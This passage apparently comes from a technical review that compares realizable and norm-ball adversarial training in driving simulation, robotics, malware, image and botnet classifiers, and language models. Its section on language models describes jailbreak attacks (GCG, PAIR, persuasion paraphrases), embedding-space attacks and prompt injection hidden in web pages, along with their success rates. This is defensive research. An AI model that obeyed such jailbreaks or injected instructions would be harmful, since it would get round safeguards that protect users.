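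When a competent driving program controlled the car, this reduced the collision rate from 37.5% to 5.0% in one simulated town and from 30.0% to 5.7% in another. Subtracting a penalty from the adversary's reward was less effective, with collision rates of 11.3% and 24.3%. A low collision rate doesn't prove that the remaining scenarios are useful, since a gentler adversary would lower it too.

In a more relevant test, reported in an appendix, Chen and colleagues trained new driving policies in three kinds of traffic. Both adversaries had the same reward and limits on acceleration and steering, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the region. The table gives the trained policies' collision rates.

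| Traffic during training | Ordinary traffic, Town05 | Ordinary traffic, Town02 | FREA traffic, Town05 | FREA traffic, Town02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |
| Adversary without the region | 17% | 40% | 36% | 79% |
| FREA | 3% | 40% | 31% | 73% |

FREA's policy did best in three of the four tests, but most of the gains were modest, and two of the three wins were against the adversary it trained with. It also crashed in up to 73% of runs in traffic that is supposed to leave it a way to avoid crashing. Either the policies were weak or the region contains many states that no policy could survive.

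*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of region to filter the output of a traffic model. Twice a second, the model ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate by how likely a human driver is to choose them. SaFeR keeps the 20 most likely. Among those that leave the other car inside the region, it picks the one that brings the two cars closest together. If none of the 20 do, it picks the one with the lowest V_h.

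Removing the region from SaFeR raised the collision rate from 76.1% to 82.7%, measured with a car that replays a recorded drive and can't react. The share of scenarios that a reacting planner could solve fell from 86.5% to 52.7%. Using the region therefore removed many apparently unsolvable scenarios without weakening the attacks much. The result may overstate the region's benefit, because Cui and colleagues learned the region from data that the same planner had helped generate. They used the scenarios for testing, not for training a driving policy.

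### ScenePilot

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a feasible region like FREA's depends on the controller, so it can label a situation unsolvable when a better controller could escape it. They calculate solvability from braking distances instead. Their adversary looks for situations that a car could physically survive but the current policy does not.

For a car at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f, with maximum braking a_r and a_f, the gap needed to avoid a collision by braking alone is

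$$d=\max\left[\frac{v_r^2}{2a_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_f},\ \ \frac{(v_r-v_f)^2}{2(a_r-a_f)}\right]$$

The left-hand term compares the two stopping distances. The right-hand term matters if the rear car is faster but brakes harder, because the gap is then smallest when the speeds become equal. ScenePilot makes a similar calculation for sideways movement. It also estimates the time t until a collision and allows for an evasive move of up to ½at² along the other axis. With c for the actual clearances and l for this allowance, the physical score is

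$$\sigma=1-\left\lVert\frac{(d-c-l)_+}{d}\right\rVert_2$$

where the division is separate for each axis and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. Ruan and colleagues treat a moment as solvable if σ is at least 0.

This cut-off can be too lenient. If the car has only half the distance it needs on both axes, even after the allowance, σ is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29, and the moment still counts as solvable. The assumed braking limits can cause the opposite error. ScenePilot assumes that the policy's car can brake at 3 m/s² and other cars at 4 m/s². A car at 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s then needs a gap of 25 m, but 3.3 m would be enough if it could brake at 7.8 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. The 3 m/s² limit may suit the simulated cars, since FREA uses the same limit in the same benchmark, but it would exclude many situations that a real car could survive.

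A small network, the *risk predictor* Φ, estimates how close the current policy is to a crash on a scale from 0 to 1. It learns during simulation from collisions and from the distance to the nearest adversarial car. A collision's weight in the estimate halves for about every 1.4 seconds it lies in the future, so the estimate mostly reflects the next few seconds.

The adversary tries to maximize the predicted risk while keeping σ above a threshold ε. A limit on the average over a run could still allow one unavoidable crash, so ScenePilot uses *step-level shielding* instead. If σ is below ε at the current or next step, the update for that step uses only the effect of the adversary's action on σ. Otherwise it uses only the effect on risk. This resembles FREA's switch but uses a formula instead of a learned region. The shielding shapes what the adversary learns but doesn't block a violation when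 it happens.

During training, the safety margin ε cycles through eight values between 0 and 0.35. In the scenarios for which Ruan and colleagues report figures, the collision rate was 37.6% with ε below 0.1, 10.7% with ε between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35. A wide margin thus removes the failures the policy was supposed to learn from.

Two ablations each kept only one signal. With red-light runners, the collision rate was 0.37 with the risk signal alone, 0.75 with the physical score alone and 0.93 with both. For right turns, the rates were 0.12, 0.74 and 0.91. The low rates with risk alone are unsurprising, because that version used the predictor as an upper limit on danger rather than something to maximize. No version removed both limits, and the ablations measure how often the scenarios cause crashes, not how much a policy learns from them.

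### Does training on solvable scenarios help?

Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned a driving policy on the generated scenarios. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same policy on scenarios from ChatScene, an earlier generator that writes scenarios as code. They trained separately for each of eight traffic situations, using eight routes, and tested on two other routes with about 40 cases per situation. The table gives the collision rates.

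| Situation | Before | After ChatScene | After ScenePilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle on a straight road | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Obstacle while turning | 0.850 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Lane change | 0.775 | 0.550 | 0.125 |
| Overtaking | 0.940 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Red-light runner | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Unprotected left turn | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.075 |
| Right turn | 0.850 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
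| Crossing | 0.860 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.854 | 0.134 | 0.072 |

ScenePilot's lower average comes entirely from lane changes and left turns. Over the other six situations, ChatScene averages 0.021 and ScenePilot 0.063. Across all the situations, ChatScene did better in two and equally well in three.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of solvability, because ChatScene is a different generator and its scenarios differ in many other ways. A proper test would run ScenePilot with and without σ and fine-tune a policy on each set of scenarios.

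Long fine-tuning could also make a policy so cautious that it stops. Ruan and colleagues therefore considered only versions that completed more than 30% of the route on average, and reported the one with the fewest collisions. A car that stops halfway could pass this test, but the benchmark's overall score, which also counts route completion, rose from 0.525 to 0.869 with ChatScene and 0.898 with ScenePilot. The policies therefore did not reduce collisions merely by standing still.

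### Physics that the current policy can handle

A situation that some policy could survive may still be too hard for the one in training. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, therefore apply a stricter test to four-legged robots, and ask whether the current policy can recover. Their method has no adversary. It varies the robot's physics at random in seven groups, including motor strength, mass, external pushes and centre of mass, and gradually widens the ranges:

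1. Choose one group, widen its range and continue training.
2. Check that the robot stays up for at least 85% of a full episode on average and follows its commands closely enough.
3. Check that its performance under the last approved ranges has fallen by no more than 5%.
4. If it passes both checks, save the policy and approve the wider range. If not, go back to the last saved policy and try another group or a smaller increase.

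Policies never learned to stay up reliably when they were trained on the full ranges from the start or without the return to a saved version. But failure was often temporary. The policy failed with a wider range of motor strengths after about 4,500 training rounds, then later mastered a much wider one. A program that permanently labels such a range unsolvable would lose useful training.

More variety in training didn't always help either. A policy trained on four of the groups succeeded in 36.8% of tests that changed all seven at once, compared with 28.1% for a policy trained on all seven. The policy trained on all seven did better when only friction, inertia or the starting position changed. Bai and colleagues suggest that the extra groups took training time away from combinations that the robot could still recover from.

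They also looked back at about 1,500 training phases to see whether the approved ranges grew over the three decisions after each phase. The ranges grew after 86% of the phases that passed both checks and 16% of those with short episodes. Training on conditions that the policy can't yet handle was therefore inefficient, though it sometimes helped.

### What an unavoidable crash can teach

The case for exclusion assumes that every action in an unsolvable situation is equally bad, but whether this is true depends on the reward. Suppose an obstacle appears 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Braking at 7.8 m/s² doesn't prevent the crash, but it cuts the impact speed to 8.3 m/s and the kinetic energy by 69%. Braking therefore raises the policy's reward if the crash penalty grows with impact speed, but not if the penalty is fixed.

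Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained policies for situations where a collision is imminent. One policy received a fixed penalty for any collision, and another received a penalty based on a model of injury severity. Both did better than braking in a straight line, and the injury-based policy did best. An adversary restricted to solvable situations would give such a policy less practice at limiting damage.

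Unavoidable failures can also show which earlier decisions to avoid. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, studied intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. They define a *dead-end* as a state from which death is certain whatever the doctors do. Their method gives a reward of −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The best achievable value Q_D(s,a) after treatment a in state s is then minus the lowest possible probability of death, and they limit the probability of choosing that treatment to

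$$\pi(a|s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment, so the choice of treatment no longer affects survival. But the Bellman equation carries this value back to the last state in which a different treatment could have helped. According to the analysis, 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The method could not have identified these treatments from data without dead-ends.

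The same problem affects a driving adversary that checks solvability only from the current state. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s. The adversary controls the front car, which can brake at 8 m/s², and the policy controls the rear car, which can brake at only 6 m/s². The rear car needs a gap of about 8.3 m to avoid a crash if the front car brakes fully. If the policy keeps a gap of 10 m, the adversary may brake fully. If the policy follows at 5 m, full braking would make a crash unavoidable, so the adversary may brake at no more than about 7.1 m/s². Because this restriction always leaves the tailgating car just enough room to stop, the policy can learn that tailgating is safe.

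FREA, SaFeR and ScenePilot all assess solvability from the current state, so this problem can affect them. FARR checks whether any policy could have succeeded from the start of the run. By that standard, the emergency stop is solvable, because a policy could have kept its distance. The lorry that pulls out without warning would still be excluded if no reasonable driving beforehand could have prevented the crash.

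Another option is to keep the policy out of dead-ends without restricting the adversary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) first trains a recovery policy and a network that predicts its future safety violations. The main policy then learns its task while the method overrides only actions that would lead into a dead-end. The recovery policy and its predictor still have to learn where the dead-ends are.

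Excluding situations that can occur also narrows the guarantee. FARR's worst-case return covers only the solvable set, but a policy may still face an unsolvable situation, such as a bowl in a locked cabinet. No policy can reach λ there, but some policies lose much more than others, as the 15 and 20 points in Lava World show.

Exclusion makes most sense when unsolvable cases would otherwise dominate training and the reward is the same for all failures. For driving, a better compromise would be to judge solvability from the start of the run and make the crash penalty depend on severity. Training a separate policy for every scenario, as FARR does, would take a lot of computation. Mei and colleagues use a rule-based expert driver, which takes much less, to help identify which generated scenarios are solvable, and then tune their generator to prefer those. Together with a schedule that matches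 scenarios to the policy's current ability, this reduced training steps by up to 40.6%. However, the expert driver can miss solutions that a better driver would find.

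## How the robustness obtained differs from norm-ball training

A researcher could measure what a realizable set contributes by training one policy against that set and another against a norm ball, with everything else the same, and then testing both policies against each adversary and with no adversary. In the earlier slipping-car example, each policy has the better worst case under the adversary it was trained against. Testing with only one adversary can therefore make either method look better, depending on which adversary is used.

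The comparison takes more care with neural networks. Both policies need the same number of updates and equally thorough adversaries. The smallest ball that covers the realizable set may be so large that training fails, while a smaller one leaves out realizable perturbations, so the fair approach is to try several radii and report all the results. The tests should also include a realizable attack that neither policy has trained on. Otherwise, the policy trained on the realizable set has the advantage of having already trained against the kind of attack used in the test.

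The experiments that come closest to this design mostly concern classifiers.

### Text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained some classifiers on faster, unrealistic attacks and others on slower, realistic ones, then tested them all against realistic attacks. Within each domain, both kinds of training used the same number of adversarial examples.

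The text classifiers labelled film reviews, tweets and news. TextFooler, the realistic attack, replaces words with synonyms, changing "poorly executed comedy" to "faintly executed comedy", for example. DeepWordBug, the unrealistic attack, changes single characters, such as turning "poorly" into "pKorly".

In the botnet experiments, a neural network had to recognize traffic from hijacked computers. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes one feature of the traffic and then adjusts the features that depend on it, so that the byte count still fits the packet count. The unrealistic attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), is the standard way to search a norm ball. It repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error and projects the result back into the ball.

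The malware classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. AIMED, the realistic attack, edits the program file itself and runs the edited file on an isolated machine to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks were PGD and a genetic search called MoEvA2, both of which change only the list of features the classifier reads.

The table gives percentages. For text, the test attack is PWWS, another synonym attack, which none of the classifiers had trained on. Nominal performance is accuracy without an attack, except for the botnet data, where it is a measure on which guessing would score 50. In the malware row, the unrealistic attack is PGD.

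| Data | Under realistic attack: ordinary training | Unrealistic training | Realistic training | Nominal: ordinary training | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 80.5 |
| Tweets | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| News | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| Botnet (Neris) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
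| Botnet (Rbot) | 84.9 | 100 | 100 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 59.6 |
| Botnet (Virut) | 70.8 | 100 | 100 | 80.0 | 78.8 | 71.9 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 91.2 |

The botnet experiment is the closest to the ideal comparison. PGD and FENCE had the same number of search steps and the same limit on perturbation size, so every perturbation FENCE could make was also inside PGD's ball. Both attacks also relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent through port 443. It isn't surprising, then, that training on the ball protected against FENCE. Both methods scored 100%, so the test can't show which gives more robustness, but training on the ball preserved nominal performance better on all three datasets.

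The malware result may simply be due to the small size of the unrealistic perturbations. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance each attack moved a program's features by the distance to the nearest harmless program. The average ratio was 42 for AIMED and about 0.02 for PGD and MoEvA2. Raising PGD's limit above 0.1 didn't make its perturbations larger, so testing a larger ball would have required a different search. The perturbations also differed in direction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, PGD's perturbations scored 0.39 against AIMED's, compared with at least 0.88 for the corresponding pairs in the other two domains.

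One version of MoEvA2 satisfied every feature constraint the researchers had specified, but training on it didn't help (75.8% under attack). A perturbation can satisfy the known constraints without resembling what an attacker would do.

The text experiment distinguishes attacks by how noticeable they are, rather than by whether they are realizable. Anyone can type "pKorly", so the misspellings are realizable in the sense used here, but they count as unrealistic because people and software notice them. A spelling checker caught 87% of them, compared with 7% of TextFooler's changes. Training on misspellings gave between a third and just over half as much protection against PWWS as training on synonyms did. The synonym attacks covered a wider range of the classifier's internal representations, which may explain the difference.

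Making four times as many unrealistic examples didn't improve robustness for either text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if such examples don't help at a small scale, they never will. A fourfold increase isn't enough to establish that, but it is a sensible default assumption. When unrealistic examples do help, they save a lot of time, since PGD makes one in 0.002 seconds and AIMED needs about 45 seconds to make a realistic one.

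### Stickers on stop signs

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) studied three attacks that someone could carry out with a printer: patterned eyeglass frames on a face, stickers on a stop sign, and a square patch on any object. All three were simulated on digital images.

The training adversary is simpler and covers part of the image with one rectangle. It first slides a grey rectangle across the image to find the position that causes the largest error, then uses PGD to fill the rectangle with an adversarial pattern. The rectangle covers about 5% of a traffic-sign image or 10% of a face.

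The table compares this with norm-ball training and with randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input. Norm-ball training allows each pixel to change by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Training | Traffic signs, no attack | Stop signs with stickers | Faces, no attack | Faces, 5% patch | Faces, 10% patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
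| Ordinary | 98.7 | 25.0 | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 |
| Norm ball | 97.0 | 42.5 | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2 | 62.5 | 98.8 | 62.0 | 36.3 |
| Rectangles | 92.5 | 90.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 |

Norm-ball training made the classifier robust to perturbations inside the ball. When PGD could change every pixel of a traffic sign by up to 8, the classifier scored 86.8%, compared with 24.7% for ordinary training. But that robustness carried over poorly to stickers, which lie outside the ball because they make large changes to a few pixels. With a 5% patch on faces, norm-ball training was far worse than no adversarial training.

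These results cover three of the four combinations of training and test adversaries, but the training methods compared differ in more than their feasible sets. For faces, the rectangle classifiers trained for 5 rounds and the norm-ball classifiers for 30. Wu and colleagues also reported the best settings they found for each method, and the sticker test used only 40 stop signs. The gaps between methods are large enough that these details probably don't change the ranking. However, an earlier study by Tong and colleagues found that norm-ball training can work against realizable attacks on malware classifiers.

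The rectangles aren't strictly realizable either. The adversary may put one in the sky beside a stop sign, where nobody could attach a sticker, and eyeglass frames aren't rectangular. Training on rectangles helped because they share the important property of the real attacks, a large change confined to a small area. But when a patch covered 25% of a face, far more than the rectangles in training, accuracy fell to 24.2%, not much above the 19.0% from norm-ball training.

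### A four-legged robot

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a walking policy that had helped a team win a robotics competition in underground tunnels. They chose the adversary's limits from field experience:

- It could command speeds of up to 0.5 m/s in any horizontal direction and turns of up to 0.5 radians per second.
- It could falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading by up to 3°. The real estimator was wrong by almost that much on a flat indoor floor.
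- It could push on the feet with up to 15 newtons along each axis.
- None of these could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per time step of 0.02 seconds.

These limits are the same in every state, except the rate limit, which depends on the last perturbation. No single type of attack made the robot fall, but any two together did. The adversary also made the real robot fall on flat ground using only false commands and orientation errors.

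Shi and colleagues then continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept the share low because too many attacks can make a policy overly cautious. A newly trained adversary couldn't make the retrained robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The robot also coped better with a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. Its nominal performance hardly changed. The average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s on four kinds of terrain.

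The retrained policy had more training than the original, which could account for part of the gain. A separate test suggests that the adversary mattered, because a policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons still fell under learned pushes within the same limit. Continued training against the adversary raised the force needed to make the policy fall. The experiments compare a plausible adversary with random disturbances, but not with a norm-ball adversary. A norm-ball adversary that could reverse its pushes at every step might have produced the same robustness, or a worse gait.

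### Control studies that vary the set

No control study from 2025 or 2026 appears to train the same policy on both a physically derived set and a norm ball with everything else fixed. ScenePilot's fine-tuning experiment compares two scenario generators, and RADAR's ablations never remove the feasible set. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots, directs its attacks at the states where the policy is vulnerable, and *Taming the Adversary* changes the adversary's objective. Fixed balls also keep results comparable with earlier ones, which is why *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard perturbation budget for each simulated robot.

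The nearest recent experiment is in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), where the strength of the attack depends on the state and the action. Let Q be the best achievable return after action a in state s without an attack, and Q_worst the best achievable return under the strongest attack. An attack is permitted if some policy adapted to it could still earn at least

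$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q-Q_{\text{worst}})$$

With Q = 100, Q_worst = 20 and α = 0.3, the policy must still be able to obtain a return of 44 under attack. The adversary can therefore interfere heavily in open terrain but only slightly on a narrow bridge that the policy has to cross. In a small grid world, ordinary robust planning produced a policy so cautious that it never went to the goal, while planning against the restricted attacks produced one that did. With neural networks, intermediate values of α gave policies that resisted a wide range of perturbation sizes and kept their nominal performance. These policies did better than those trained with a fixed or randomly chosen radius.

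This is direct evidence that a limit that varies with the state can be better than a constant one. But this limit, like the solvability tests in the last section, restricts how much harm the adversary may do, and the perturbations it permits may still be physically impossible.

An older comparison, by Zouitine and colleagues, did isolate a physical restriction by limiting how fast the adversary could change the robot's physical parameters. The policy trained with this limit did better than the one trained without it when the parameters changed slowly, but its worst-case performance was lower when they were fixed. The slipping-car policies showed the same kind of tradeoff.

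### Language models and impossible inputs

The best evidence that impossible perturbations can be useful comes from language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. An attacker who can only type has to search over tokens, which is slow because one token can't be changed gradually into another.

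*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary change the embeddings directly. The adversary adds a vector δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε to the embedding of each token in a harmful request, using gradient steps to choose the vectors that make a harmful answer as likely as possible. The model learns to refuse despite these changes, and also trains on ordinary conversations so that it stays helpful. Most of the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text.

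Perturbing embeddings takes 20 passes through the model for each adversarial example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks. Models trained on perturbed embeddings became much harder to jailbreak with real text. One model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained the same way but without perturbations gained no robustness, so the improvement didn't come from the extra training alone. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of tokens. Their reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four models.

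Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler model. It is a linear version of a language model that reads N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the next answer. An attacker may shift the last M examples by up to ρ each. If training used embedding perturbations of radius ε, the model's error under attack is at most of the order of

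$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+\text{a constant}$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in each direction. A larger ε makes the bound smaller, so training on embeddings can protect against changes to the input. The result is only an upper bound, however, and the actual error need not fall with it.

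In the linear model, a small change to the input causes a small change to the embedding, and a large enough ball of embeddings contains every permitted attack. In real text, swapping one word for another usually moves the embedding much further than the radius Xhonneux and colleagues use, which is between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. The ball therefore leaves out most text attacks, so robustness to those attacks has been observed but is not guaranteed.

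Later tests found large gaps. *MixAT* (2025) trained models on perturbed embeddings, on paraphrased requests, and on two combinations of these, then attacked all of them with real text. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The PAP attack, which also supplied the training paraphrases, rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. In PAIR, a second language model keeps revising the request until it works. The first four numeric columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests that succeeded, and the last gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

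| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial training | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Embeddings | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Paraphrases | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Both, in separate batches | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Embedding perturbations added to paraphrases | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

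Training on embeddings protected well against GCG's strings and less well against rewritten requests. Training on paraphrases did the reverse. Every paraphrase is realizable, but paraphrases are a small part of what an attacker can type, so this arm had a set that was too narrow. The combination in the last row starts from a paraphrase and lets the adversary search a ball around it:

$$\{\,x'+\delta:\ x'\text{ is a paraphrase of }x,\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\,\}$$

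Training on both paraphrases and embeddings led to the fewest successful attacks on all four models for which *MixAT* compares it with training on either alone. On the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded for 7.5% of requests after the combined training, compared with 82.5% after training on embeddings alone and 100% after training on paraphrases alone.

This comparison is close to ideal, but the embedding method used 760 training steps and the others used 300. Results in this field also vary between evaluations. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against their version of Zephyr and 40% against R2D2's. *MixAT* found the opposite order for the released models, with 42.5% against Xhonneux and colleagues' version and 7.5% against R2D2's.

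Cost was the original reason for using embeddings, and it is still a common one. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on text attacks as often impractical because of its cost, but the cost depends on the attack. Training Zephyr was cheaper with paraphrases (about $9) than with embeddings (about $20), partly because it took fewer steps. Training with R2D2 cost about $192.

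Training against stronger text attacks is also becoming practical. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to ignore instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or an email. For each training example, their program searches up to 240 candidate texts for the most effective one. Their method reduced the success rates of three attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with an earlier defence that used fixed templates. They also released the texts they found, so others can train on them without repeating the search.

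### The effect on nominal performance

The evidence is mixed on whether training on realizable sets preserves nominal performance better than norm-ball training. It is expected to, because the policy doesn't have to prepare for impossible events. On faces, training on rectangles didn't lower nominal accuracy, while norm-ball training lowered it by 5 points. On traffic signs, rectangle training lowered it by 6 points and norm-ball training by only 2. On the botnet data, training on the realistic attack reduced nominal performance more than norm-ball training every time. For the slipping car, the caution that helped against real slips reduced accuracy on a dry road.

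The advantage of realizable training is clearest in language models. Zephyr still answered 94% of harmless requests after training on paraphrases, but only 50% after training on embeddings, and the three other models in *MixAT* follow the same pattern. This is partly because training on paraphrases sometimes changed very little. Qwen2.5-32B answered 92% of harmless requests after this training, but at least one attack still succeeded for every harmful request. A method that adds no robustness can easily preserve nominal performance, so a fair comparison requires policies that are about equally robust.

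How much usefulness a model appears to lose also depends on the test. After training on embeddings, Zephyr refused half of the harmless requests, but its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 56.2% to 54.5%. Fu and Wang measured how often a model's answers beat those of an older reference model. Training on embeddings lowered Mistral-7B's win rate from 91% to 16% and GCG's success rate against it from 75% to 7%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell only from 91% to 77%, and GCG's success rate fell from 71% to 21%.

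### When an impossible adversary is worth using

An impossible adversary is safest to use when its set contains all the real perturbations and the policy can learn to handle the whole set. The botnet classifiers met both conditions. A norm ball that doesn't contain the real attacks can still help if its perturbations exploit the same weakness, as seems to happen with embedding perturbations and GCG. Designers have to check this by experiment before relying on the ball, but they only need to test the trained policy on a small number of realizable attacks, which can come from a slow method.

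Norm-ball training wastes effort when the ball and the real perturbations have different shapes, as with stickers. Enlarging the ball doesn't solve this. When Wu and colleagues let every pixel of a traffic sign change by up to 32, accuracy without an attack fell to 66%. In control, there may be no suitable radius if the real set depends on the action, as with the slipping car.

Saving computation is also a weaker reason to train on impossible perturbations in control problems. Finding a realizable text or working malware requires a long search, but keeping a steering error within its permitted range only requires clipping a number to an interval. Allowing impossible perturbations therefore saves little unless the constraints are as hard to satisfy as the power-flow equations.

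When realizable examples exist but are scarce, a designer can search a small ball around each one, as *MixAT* does with paraphrases. For a driving policy, the examples could be a lane detector's recorded errors in snow. The adversary would then start from a real error of a metre, and the ball around it could be small enough to rule out a heading error of 57°.

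## When the set is wrong or poorly searched

A reliable worst-case value requires a feasible set that contains every real disturbance and an adversary that finds the most harmful perturbation in that set. The set may leave out the largest real disturbances, or it may describe the wrong kind of disturbance, in which case enlarging it doesn't help. Even with a correct set, training protects poorly if the adversary tries only a small part of it.

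### Disturbances just outside the set

If a real disturbance falls outside Δ(s,a) but close to it, a weaker guarantee may survive. Let d_t be the distance from the real perturbation at step t to the nearest permitted one, and suppose that moving a perturbation by one unit changes the expected reward plus discounted future value by at most L. The disturbance at step t then costs at most L·d_t more than the worst permitted one. Adding up the steps gives

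$$\text{real expected return}\ \ge\ V^{\pi}(s_0)-L\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t d_t\Big]$$

where V^π is the worst-case value under Δ. If the disturbance is 0.1 outside the set at every step and γ = 0.99, the return can fall up to 10L below the worst-case value.

For the slipping car, L is 1, because an extra metre of slip moves the car by one metre. Under full steering, a real slip of 1.6 metres is 1.5 metres outside the ball of radius 0.1, so the bound on the cost rises from the earlier, false 0.1 to the correct 1.6. In other tasks L can be huge. If a crash carries a fixed penalty, for example, one more centimetre of slip may add the whole penalty by sending the car into a barrier.

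*Globalized robust optimization*, which *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (2022) credits to Ben-Tal and colleagues, includes such a bound in the problem from the start. It uses an inner set Z and a larger outer set Q. A constraint f ≤ 0 on the decision x must hold everywhere in Z, while outside Z the violation may grow only with distance:

$$f(x,\delta)\le\alpha\,\mathrm{dist}(\delta,Z)\quad\text{for every }\delta\in Q$$

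*Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) applies the idea to multi-step games, with Q as the set of all physically possible perturbations. (The printed formula uses the distance to Q, which would be zero for every perturbation in Q.) Two recent methods for single decisions also aim for a gradual loss. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) starts from an acceptable cost and looks for the decision whose excess over that cost grows most slowly as the outcome moves away from the prediction. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives a guarantee that weakens smoothly as the prediction error grows.

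In adversarial training, a designer could let the adversary choose disturbances outside Δ(s,a), within a wider set Q, and charge it a penalty of α per unit of distance from Δ(s,a). Let d_t be that distance at step t, and let W be the lowest value of E[Σγᵗ(r_t + αd_t)] that any such adversary can cause. Then the policy's expected return under any real disturbance in Q is at least W − αE[Σγᵗd_t]. The designer doesn't need to know L to get this bound.

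The size of the penalty for exceeding the assumed set determines how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose the slipping car's designer expects slips of at most 0.1 but lets the adversary go up to the true limit of 0.1 + 1.5|u|, with a penalty of α per unit above 0.1. The worst case for a correction u towards the centre, after subtracting the penalty, is 1.1 + (0.5 − 1.5α)|u|. The best choice is therefore not to steer if α is below ⅓, as under the correct set, and to steer fully if α is above ⅓.

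### Unforeseen attacks

A distance is useful only when the real disturbance is of the same kind as those in the set. If the set contains only steering errors, for example, a distance isn't useful for fog in a camera image. Research on image classifiers has tested how well training against one kind of perturbation protects against others.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack. Four of the attacks were new, including fog and snow that an optimizer adjusts to cause as many errors as possible. To score a classifier against an attack, they added up its accuracy at six attack sizes and expressed the total as a percentage of the total of the best accuracies that training against that same attack achieves at those sizes. The last column of the table averages this score over six attacks that the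 classifiers had not been trained against. L∞ and L2 training use norm balls with p = ∞ and p = 2, and pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Score against L∞ attacks | Score against unforeseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
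| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ with ε = 8 and L2 with ε = 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |

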